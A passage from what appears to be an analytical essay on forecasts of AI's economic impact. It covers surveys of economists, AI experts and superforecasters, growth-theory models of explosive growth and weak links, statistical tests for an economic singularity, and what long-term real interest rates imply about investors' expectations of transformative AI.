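| Economists | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 14.7% |
| AI experts | 0.2% | 2.2% | 7.5% | 15.9% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Public | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 12.4% |

(The paper's text gives 14.3% instead of 14.7% for economists.)

In the rapid scenario, economists think a collapse in labor force participation by 2050 is about three times as likely as growth above 10%. The pooled forecast has a floor at 45%, which hides some much lower answers. A quarter of the superforecasters gave at least a 10% chance that participation falls to 15% or lower. In a shorter version of the survey that Karger and colleagues ran on LEAP in February 2026, a quarter of the computer scientists gave a median forecast of 30% or lower.

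The typical forecast is much milder. These are the medians for 2050:

| Outcome | Recent figure | Economists | Economists, if rapid | AI experts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 40.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
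| AI's share of US electricity | 1.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 19.5% |

Under rapid AI progress, economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050, because they expect people to stop looking for work and so no longer count as unemployed. They expect labor force participation to fall from about 62% to 55%. Participation also falls in the slow scenario, so Karger and colleagues attribute only about four of those seven percentage points to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs.

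The public's forecasts are similar to economists' or slightly milder, but the two groups favor different policies. Among the public, 57% support a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Economists prefer retraining, which 72% of them support, although they expect it to add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030 even if AI progress is rapid.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

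Economists can disagree about growth because some expect better AI than others, or because they disagree about how the same AI would affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the first explanation matters more: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues concluded that differing views of AI's economic effects matter more.

They illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters. The first sees a 40% chance of rapid AI progress and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The second sees a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Weighted by these probabilities, the first expects growth of 4.4% and the second about 2.8%, mainly because the two disagree about how likely rapid progress is. If real economists' forecasts differed for the same reason, Cunningham would be right.

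Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the real pooled forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts:

| Source of the spread among economists | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about AI's effects | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about AI's effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about AI's pace | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
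| Disagreement about AI's pace | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from individuals' own uncertainty about what will happen, however capable AI becomes. The rest is disagreement between individuals, and about 98% of that disagreement concerns the effects of AI.

Disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for only 0.3% of the variance, while individuals' own uncertainty about that pace accounts for about 4.9%. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, praises the survey as the best set of estimates available, but repeats a claim that attributes the full 5.2% to disagreement about AI's capabilities.

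The value in the last row of the table is small because economists expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If one economist gives it a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, that disagreement accounts for only about 0.13 points of the difference between their growth forecasts. Cunningham's explanation requires economists to agree that the effect is large.

The method favours Karger and colleagues' conclusion in a few ways. One is that they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave a full range only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. Merging them hides the widest disagreement about AI's pace, which is over the chance of slow progress. But a rough calculation suggests that separating them would add only one or two percentage points to the last row, because the economists' medians for slow and moderate progress are 0.6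 points apart for 2025 to 2029.

They also dropped people whose answers were inconsistent, which removed 16% of economists from the analysis of growth in the late 2040s. Answers fail this check when someone thinks rapid AI progress is fairly likely and would change growth a lot, but gives a narrow range for growth overall. So the check tends to remove the people who expect the pace of AI to affect growth most.

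The dates are a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so the 2025 to 2029 growth period ends before then, and differences in AI's pace have little time to affect growth. For the late 2040s, the scenarios leave out nearly two decades of further progress. Two people could assume the same AI in 2030 but disagree about whether it then stalls or keeps improving, and the method would count this disagreement about AI as one about economic effects.

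Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different mixtures of abilities within one scenario, which is a milder version of this problem. They reply that the written explanations were fairly consistent, but this only answers the worry about 2030, not the one about 2050. The survey shows that economists who agree about AI in 2030 still disagree about growth, but not how much of that disagreement would remain if they also agreed about AI in 2045.

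### A superforecaster who expected 32%

At least one participant fits this description. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part says he was "shocked by the extent of the disagreement" between his forecasts and everyone else's. He no longer has his original answers, but in LEAP's February survey he gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% interval from 11% to 85%. Growth of 32% a year would make the US economy about 260 times as large after two decades, compared with 1.6 times as large at the economists' 2.5%.

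He expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress to 2030 is moderate or rapid, with only a couple of years' difference between the two scenarios. He suspects that many others assumed AI would stop improving around 2030, which let them avoid making strange predictions about later years. He also thinks it makes little sense to separate what AI can do from how fast it spreads, because a capable enough AI could start companies and staff them with other AIs.

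If this superforecaster had given a similar answer in the original survey, he alone, as one of about 35 superforecasters in the pool, would have put more than 2% of the pooled probability above 10% growth. The published figure is 0.4%. He may have answered more cautiously the first time, or the consistency checks may have removed his forecast.

Bayesian Investor also doubts that the AI experts are typical. Karger and colleagues listed 2,209 AI industry staff, before removing duplicates, and only 30 completed the survey. The employees who expected the least impact from AI may have been the most likely to have the eight hours it took. LEAP provides a partial check because it recruited people separately and gave them a shorter version. Its AI experts forecast growth of 6.0% in the late 2040s under rapid progress, compared with 5.3% in the original survey, and its economists forecast 4.0% instead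 of 3.5%. Both forecasts are higher but still far below 30%, so the length of the survey probably didn't drive away a large group of people who expect explosive growth.

LEAP's results can't rule out anchoring in the same way, because the same institute ran both surveys with much the same questions. The original survey displayed past growth rates prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have stuck too closely to them. The survey's prizes also rewarded well-written reasons, because forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet. Respondents who saw decades of growth between 0% and 5% and had to justify their answers in writing had good reason to stay close to that range.

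Bayesian Investor thinks many of the forecasts are too cautious by a factor of about ten, because he expects AI to remove the shortage of labour and growth then to depend on how fast factories can build robots. Few of the written reasons address that argument. One economist did enter 20% growth for a best case of "material utopia for all", but added that such numbers become "somewhat meaningless at this point".

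## What growth theory says about extreme outcomes

Growth theorists have long studied the idea that AI could end the shortage of labour. In their standard models, the economy can make more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. AI that can do the workers' jobs removes this limit, because the economy can then build its own workforce. How likely extremely fast growth is in a model depends mostly on how completely AI replaces people and how much harder new ideas become to find.

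### More output buys more AI

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the main models. The simplest case is an economy in which machines can do all the work, including building more machines. If every 100 machines add 30 more each year, after allowing for wear and for what people consume, output grows by about 30% a year without any new ideas. If better technology raises that number from 30 to 40 and then to 50, growth accelerates.

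Limited natural resources slow growth, but they account for less than 5% of costs today. With a fixed population and fixed land, long-run growth equals the rate at which technology improves divided by the share of costs that goes to things the economy can't build. Workers and land together account for about two-thirds of costs, so technology that improves by 1% a year produces growth of 1.5% a year. If AI replaces workers and land is the only such cost left, at 5% of the total, the same 1% improvement produces growth of 20% a year.

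AI that does research creates another loop, in which higher output pays for more AI researchers and their ideas raise output again. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by about a third of 1%. Suppose a discovery improves technology by 1%, which raises output and research effort by 1% each. The extra research improves technology by another 0.33%, and the next round adds 0.11%. The gains keep shrinking, and the total improvement, including the original 1%, comes to 1.5%.

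Higher output also pays for more machines, which makes each round larger. Growth explodes if

r / (1 − a) > 1

where r is the percentage improvement in technology from 1% more research effort, and a is the share of costs that goes to machines. The table starts from a 1% improvement in technology and shows the size of the next one.

| What AI automates | Rise in output | Next improvement if r = 1/3 | Next improvement if r = 3/5 |
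|---|---|---|---|
| Research only (a = 1/3) | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Research and production (a = 95%) | 20% | 6.7% | 12% |

The loop fades in the top row and explodes in the bottom one. The higher value of r is an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that average ability fell as the research profession grew, which made research look less productive than it was. An AI company could avoid this fall in ability by copying its best model. Trammell and Korinek also put r above 1 for software and at about 5 for computer chips, assuming those fields owed little to discoveries elsewhere. At such values, automating research could be enough by itself to make the loop explode.

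The simplest equation for accelerating growth combines all of this into one number:

growth rate = g × Y^(Φ − 1)

Here Y is output relative to its starting level, g is the initial growth rate, and Φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this equation with initial growth of 4.2% and Φ = 2.06 to approximate its fastest scenario. The table adds two cases with weaker feedback.

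| Years from start | Growth if Φ = 0.5 | Growth if Φ = 1 | Growth if Φ = 2.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 38% |
| 22 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 204% |

In the last column, output becomes infinite after a little over 22 years (Jones and Tonetti give 23). No real economy could produce infinite output, so something outside the equation would have to stop the acceleration first. Growth passes 30% only in the 20th year, about three years before output becomes infinite.

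### The case for a thick upper tail

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth could become about ten times faster if AI can broadly replace human labour. One reason is the feedback loop, and another is that the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months, and at that rate the number of virtual researchers would grow 64-fold in five years. Erdil and Besiroglu's third reason, which doesn't depend on the feedback loop, is that automating much of the economy within a short period would itself produce a large jump in output.

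Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce energy and land, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They conclude that none of these rules it out, but that nobody should be highly confident in it either. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI that can broadly replace labour exists. This figure reflects their judgement of how strong the objections are and was not calculated from a model.

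Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities. Their results show how the long-run outcome depends on what AI automates:

| What AI automates | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology keeps improving | Keeps accelerating |
| Production | Land takes a small, fixed share of costs | Faster but steady |
| Research | Weak feedback | Faster but steady |
| Research | Strong feedback | Infinite at a finite date |
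| Research | Hard limit on working in parallel | Faster but steady |
| Both | Resources never become a hard limit | Infinite at a finite date, in most cases |

They also argue that even if robots never get cheaper, rapid growth will probably come at some point, because rising wages will make robots worth buying. This supports a long tail of late dates, so a forecaster can accept it and still expect nothing unusual before 2050.

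Other models produce explosive growth much sooner. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, allow discoveries in one field to speed up research in others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

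That speed may depend on an assumption most such models share, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test improvements in sequence. If the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the explosion happens as these models predict. Slower improvement delays it, and slow enough improvement prevents it. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve, so the six-year figure deserves little confidence.

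### Weak links

The argument for giving extreme growth a low probability is that AI may not be able to do every task. Suppose a builder takes ten hours to renovate a room, and machines then do nine hours of that work instantly. She still spends an hour on each room, so her output rises only tenfold.

Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links". If tasks that account for a share s of costs become infinitely productive, they calculate that output rises by a factor of

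(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and at σ = 1 or above it can do without any one of them, so output becomes infinite. When s is 90%, output rises tenfold if σ is 0.5, and only 2.7-fold at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. They also apply the formula to cognitive labour, which they assume makes up a third of the economy. Infinite productivity there raises output by less than a fifth.

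These gains are so small partly because the formula holds the inputs to every other task fixed. The builder moved all her time to the task that machines couldn't do, but the workers in the formula don't move. If the freed workers and equipment can all switch to the remaining 10% of the economy, ten times as much work gets done there, and every gain is ten times larger:

| σ | Freed workers do nothing else | Freed workers switch to the remaining tasks |
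|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, since an accountant can't become an electrician overnight but might retrain in a few years.

Weak links also limit how much richer the economy gets without limiting how fast that happens. A tenfold gain over 40 years is growth of 6% a year, but the same gain over ten years is 26% a year, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. Past technologies spread slowly, but a forecaster who expects AI to spread much faster can accept the weak-links argument and still expect a decade of very fast growth.

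If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks are running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. This slowdown is an extreme form of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards services whose productivity rises slowly, such as teaching, as everything else gets cheaper.

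Jones and Tonetti simulate the US economy with two rates of improvement in machines:

| | Machines improve as in US business since 1950 | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual productivity growth, minus workers' | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If AI can eventually do every task | No visible difference for 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |

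In the slower simulation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. Both simulations use the same σ, so weak links make extreme outcomes unlikely only if machines also improve slowly.

The 3.6-point estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and say when machines had taken them over. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. That would make the slow simulation even slower, so the error could shrink the tail as well as enlarge it.

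The long-run results are even more sensitive. The slow simulation has Φ = 0.95, just below the level at which growth explodes. In the version where human work shrinks towards zero but never disappears, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, though this takes far longer than a century. Long-run growth would be 9% a year with Φ = 0.90 and 32% with Φ = 0.97.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor, the superforecaster who expected growth of 32%, also disputes the timing in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), where he expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for.

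### Small gains in the near term

Daron Acemoglu uses a different method to estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He works out which tasks AI can affect and how much the economy gains from each. As Karger and colleagues summarise his argument, most of these tasks are worth little, or AI can't yet do them reliably, or both. His estimate adds up to a total gain of less than 1% after ten years.

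Other economists get larger estimates from similar methods. Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how many tasks are profitable to automate and how quickly firms adopt AI. Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimate 0.25 to 0.6 points and warn that sectors with little AI could hold back overall growth, as Baumol's argument implies.

Trammell and Korinek observe that Acemoglu's work and Aghion and Bunel's focus on production rather than research, so their calculations mostly leave out the feedback loop through research that could make growth accelerate. Acemoglu could be right about the next decade and growth could still explode in the 2050s. His estimate is a good reason to expect little growth from AI like today's, but it is weak evidence about how likely much more capable systems are to produce an extreme outcome.

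### Looking for signs in the data

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus tried to settle the question with statistics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reasoned that an economy close to explosive growth should already look unusual, and concluded that the singularity was not near. The published version, from 2021, proposed six signs:

- machines becoming close substitutes for workers
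- faster productivity growth
- a rising share of income going to capital
- a rising ratio of capital to output
- a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock
- growing productivity gains that official statistics miss

Trammell and Korinek report that extending the tests to 2025 doesn't change his conclusions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats part of the exercise every month. It keeps three of the signs and drops the others. Two were hard to measure, and an explosion could raise or lower the third, the capital-to-output ratio. It also adds new signs, such as energy use and real interest rates, making 12 in total. On 1 July 2026, six gave neutral evidence, four mild and two strong, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

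If nothing had changed, each indicator would have a 20% chance of scoring mild or higher, so two or three of the 12 might do so by chance. Six did. But the lab compares each indicator with a trend held flat from 2010, so a series that keeps rising as before will eventually score "strong". Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, fit this description. Growth in output and productivity, which would matter most in an explosion, was neutral.

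Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, is more optimistic about productivity than its tracker's results suggest. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. In July the tracker still showed no break in labour productivity. One year of high growth is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and 2.7% is far below explosive growth.

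The tests detect some kinds of explosion better than others. If robots gradually took over production, the growth rate and capital's share of income should rise well before the explosion. If the feedback loop began in AI research, the economy might look normal until shortly before growth took off. Spending on computers and related equipment is less than 2% of US output, so even if it grew by 50% in a year, it would directly add less than one percentage point to growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that calm data can't rule out sudden change, because the theory that predicts such a change also predicts calm data beforehand.

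### Catastrophe and the lower tail

We can learn much less about collapse from growth models. Trammell and Korinek write that an AI catastrophe that ends all economic activity would be perhaps the most extreme economic transformation, but none of the scenarios they tabulate includes one. Other economists have studied how much consumption people should give up to reduce the risk. Their calculations take the probability of catastrophe as an input, so they can't be evidence of how likely catastrophe is.

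Weak links do matter for the lower tail. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its dangers, since breaking one link can disable the whole chain. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The equation behind the tenfold example shows how lopsided this is. Take an industry that accounts for 2% of the economy, as software does, and set σ to 0.5. Making the industry infinitely productive raises total output by 2%. Cutting its output to a hundredth of the normal level, with everything else unchanged, lowers total output by 66%:

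1 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 100) ≈ 0.34

People would find substitutes over time, so a loss this large would probably not last. But if economists assume that tasks are hard to substitute when AI improves them, they should assume the same when AI disrupts them. This assumption makes extreme growth less likely, but it also makes large losses more likely, at least for a while.

Output can also grow rapidly while most people get poorer. In one of Trammell and Korinek's cases, where machines are perfect substitutes for workers and land is limited, wages fall towards zero as the economy booms. Someone who looked only at a growth forecast would count this as a good outcome.

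### From models to odds

A forecaster has to judge how likely a model's assumptions are to get a probability from it. Suppose an economist gives a 90% chance to Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation and a 10% chance to the fast one with every task automated. Her median forecast for growth in 2050 is a conventional 2% to 2.5%, but she also sees a 10% chance of explosive growth before 2060. To bring that chance below 1%, she would have to be more than 99% sure that machines won't improve that quickly or that some essential work will always need people. Growth theory doesn't establish whether that belief would be correct.

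## What the level of interest rates says about AI

Bond investors bet money on what they expect in the coming decades, whether or not they have AI in mind. Someone who buys a 30-year government bond gives up spending now so that she can spend more in the 2050s. She has little reason to do this if she expects to be dead or enormously rich by then.

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to forecast AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If investors expected transformative AI soon, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up the real interest rate (the return on a safe loan after inflation). The US 30-year real rate was only 1.6%, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly mistaken. By November 2026 the rate had doubled to about 3.2%, and the same reasoning now supports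 a much less definite conclusion.

### Why riches and extinction both raise rates

A saver deciding whether to lend $100 for a year weighs the enjoyment of spending it today against the enjoyment of spending the $100 plus interest next year. The market interest rate settles at the level where the typical saver is indifferent between the two.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people who already spend a lot. In the standard version its value is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption and γ (gamma) measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to her, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. The saver is indifferent when

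1 = e^(r − ρ − δ) × the average of e^(−γx)

where r is the real interest rate and x is the growth of her consumption over the year, measured in logarithms. If x follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ, that average equals e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

- ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra weight people give to spending now.
- δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction, which makes saving pointless.
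- γg is expected growth multiplied by the dislike of uneven consumption. People who expect to be richer see less reason to save.
- ½γ²σ² is the effect of uncertainty, which lowers the rate because people who might end up poor want safe savings.

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and γ at 1. With extinction and uncertainty left out, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. Real rates in the data they collected had never gone above 5%.

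Since δ and γg both raise the interest rate, a high rate could mean that investors expect either extreme abundance or human extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that the two have the same effect on bond yields in a model of this type, because an extra dollar is worth nothing in either case. Chow and colleagues' main simulation gives a similar result, with the 30-year rate rising only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance that AI kills everyone on arrival is raised from 0% to 100%.

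Fear of a catastrophe that people would survive has the opposite effect and lowers interest rates. If AI caused a war or a financial collapse that halved incomes, survivors would badly need their savings, so people who fear such an event save more. An investor who worries about both kinds of disaster might therefore demand an ordinary yield.

### The evidence that rates follow growth

The equation is hard to test with most bonds because they pay fixed sums of money, so researchers have to estimate how much inflation investors expected before they can work out a real rate. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, such as US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). The payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yield is already a real rate, apart from small distortions.

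In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Based on the ten-year real US yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, the fitted line forecasts growth of 2.6% a year. This evidence is weaker than the number of points on the chart suggests, because the American data begin in 1999 and so contain only two full decades that don't overlap, and the four economies tend to boom and slump together.

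A stronger test compares interest rates with what forecasters expected at the time. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When expected long-run growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. A June 2026 version of the paper, cited by Andrews and Farboodi, also finds a positive link. Earlier studies, which mostly used cruder measures of inflation or shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative link.

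Growth expectations still explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in rates. The 2023 paper's main estimates also exclude surveys in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point, to keep outliers from distorting the results. The results mostly hold with those surveys included, but the main estimates are based on small changes in expectations, and a jump to 30% growth would be far larger.

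The exact estimate of γ hardly matters for a scenario that extreme, because growth of 30% puts the real rate at 16% even if γ is only 0.5. It matters much more for a milder boom. At the same γ, growth of 5% instead of 2% would add just 1.5 points to the rate, and a change of that size could easily have other causes.

Nobody has measured how real rates respond to the risk of extinction, so the evidence comes from people who learn about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner.

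Chow and colleagues give conflicting evidence from the Cold War. Their post reports that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, but their paper describes surveys in which a higher perceived risk was associated with more saving. Either response might be reasonable, since survivors of a nuclear war could need savings.

### What one yield can reveal

Suppose transformative AI arrives within T years with probability P, and money is worthless to investors afterwards because they are dead or already have everything they want. A bond that pays out in year T is then worth having only if AI hasn't arrived, so its price falls by the fraction P. Its yield rises by

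−ln(1 − P) / T

A 20% chance of arrival adds 0.74 percentage points to the yield when spread over 30 years (−ln(0.8) = 0.223, divided by 30). Over ten years it adds 2.2 points, because the same loss has to be made up in a third of the time.

| Chance of arrival before the bond pays | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.17 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.74 points |
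| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 75% | 13.9 points | 4.6 points |

These are the largest increases that each probability can cause. If money keeps some of its value after AI arrives, the same probability raises yields by less. So if AI has raised a yield by a known amount, the formula gives the lowest probability of arrival that investors could be assigning.

The formula also can't be used to work out an investor's full forecast from the interest rate they demand, because different forecasts can give the same rate. Each row of the next table shows the chances that one investor might give to four outcomes over the next 30 years. With γ at 1 and ordinary growth at 2% a year, all four investors demand the same extra 0.74 percentage points of interest.

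| Investor | Extreme boom | Extinction | No growth at all | Ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Pessimist | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Undecided | 10% | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Expects upheaval | 30% | 10% | 24% | 36% |

The last investor thinks an ordinary future is less likely than not, but she demands the same yield as the others. Her fear of three decades without growth makes saving more attractive, which cancels half the effect of a possible boom or extinction. An investor who expected neither a boom nor extinction could also demand 0.74 points more, if she saw a 40% chance that AI would make incomes twice as high as they would be without it.

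Comparing yields on bonds of different lengths can at least distinguish early dates from late ones. If the whole 20% chance falls within the next ten years, the ten-year yield rises by up to 2.2 points. If it all falls later, the ten-year yield doesn't move. The 30-year yield is the same in both cases.

### The test in 2023

Chow and colleagues applied their model to a forecast based on the work of Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. In that forecast, transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year until 2036 and 4% a year after that, or about 63% over 30 years. They assumed that if transformative AI arrived, there was a 15% chance it would cause extinction and an 85% chance growth would jump to 30%.

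The model put the 30-year real rate at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% in a world with no prospect of transformative AI. The difference of 3.1 points is close to the 3.3 points that the simple formula gives for a 63% chance. In other words, growth of 30% makes extra money nearly worthless soon enough that the formula is a good approximation. They then tried other dates:

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
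|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual rate was 1.6%, so they argued that investors were rejecting Cotra's dates and any earlier ones. Yields on other bonds supported the same conclusion. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power over its term.

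Without AI, the model predicted a rate of 2.8%, but the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity and say that readers should look at how much AI adds to the predicted rate, not at its level. That is reasonable, but the 1.2-point error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Even in 2023, then, the level of rates was strong evidence against the last two rows of the table, moderate evidence against Cotra's forecast and almost no evidence against the first two rows.

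### Real yields in 2026

Long-term real yields have since risen substantially. The US 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% at the start of 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. On 19 November, the Treasury's auction of ten-year TIPS cleared at a yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since 2002, and 30-year TIPS yielded about 3.2%.

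If AI had caused the entire rise in yields since the end of 2022, the formula would imply at least a 12% chance of arrival within ten years and at least a 38% chance within 30. Those figures are fairly close to the LEAP experts' forecasts for AGI of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. But if other things caused the rise, the yields provide no evidence that investors expect transformative AI. A 20% chance by 2043 would raise the 30-year yield by less than the 1.6 points it has gained, so today's yields are consistent with that forecast but are only weak evidence for it.

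Interest rates are still incompatible with very early dates for an economic explosion. Metaculus forecasters give general AI about a 75% chance of existing by October 2036. If investors agreed and expected its arrival to make money worthless, the ten-year yield would be almost 14 percentage points higher than otherwise. Investors must therefore either expect general AI later or expect money to stay useful for a good while after it arrives. The second is quite possible, since the Metaculus question tests what an AI can do, not how it affects the economy.

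#### Rival explanations for the rise

Chow and colleagues blamed the rise in interest rates during 2022 on high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. In March 2026, Halperin still thought monetary policy was probably the main reason rates had risen since the pandemic.

Tight money is a less convincing explanation for the rise in yields since the end of 2022. Central banks have most control over short-term rates, so their decisions should affect rates over the next ten years more than rates over the 20 years after that. A 30-year yield is roughly an average in which the ten-year yield counts once and the rate for the following 20 years counts twice. By this calculation, the later rate was about 3.3% in November 2026. It had risen by about 1.7 points since the end of 2022, compared with 1.3 points for the ten-year yield.

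Government deficits fit this pattern better, because a government that expects to borrow heavily for decades has to keep finding buyers for its long-term debt. Another possible explanation unrelated to AI is that investors are demanding more compensation for the risk of holding such long bonds.

Faster expected growth could also explain the rise in real rates. If each extra point of expected growth adds half a point to real rates, as the survey evidence suggests, growth expectations would need to have risen by more than three points to explain the whole rise. No group that Karger and colleagues surveyed has an unconditional median forecast close to that. Part of the rise could still come from a minority of investors who expect an enormous boom.

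AI may also be raising rates because technology companies are borrowing huge sums to build data centres, competing with other borrowers for the same savings. Halperin thought this borrowing was probably already pushing up rates, and gave the example of a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta. A company can borrow to build a data centre simply because it expects to sell AI services at a profit in 2028, so AI could be responsible for a good part of the rise even if no investor considered transformative AI.

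A drop in yields during a sharp fall in AI shares would be weak evidence for any one of these causes. If hopes for AI are holding yields up, yields should fall when those hopes fade. They should also fall if investors expect companies to build fewer data centres, and they often fall in any stock market panic, because frightened investors buy government bonds. It would be more informative if yields failed to fall, because all three forces push them down.

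Andrews and Farboodi found that yields have also tended to fall around the release of new AI models. This counts against the view that growing excitement about AI explains the rise in yields.

Halperin thinks the 2026 figures show that bond investors still rule out 30% growth in the near future, but he said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth. Growth of 5% a year would be extraordinary for the United States, and it is more than most economists expect even if AI progress is rapid. Nearly all the outcomes that mainstream forecasters are arguing about would therefore be hard to detect in bond yields.

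### How fear can hide hope

The equation predicts that uncertainty lowers rates, but ordinary fluctuations in consumption growth are too small to matter. With γ at 2 and growth varying by about two percentage points from year to year, the last term lowers the yield by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

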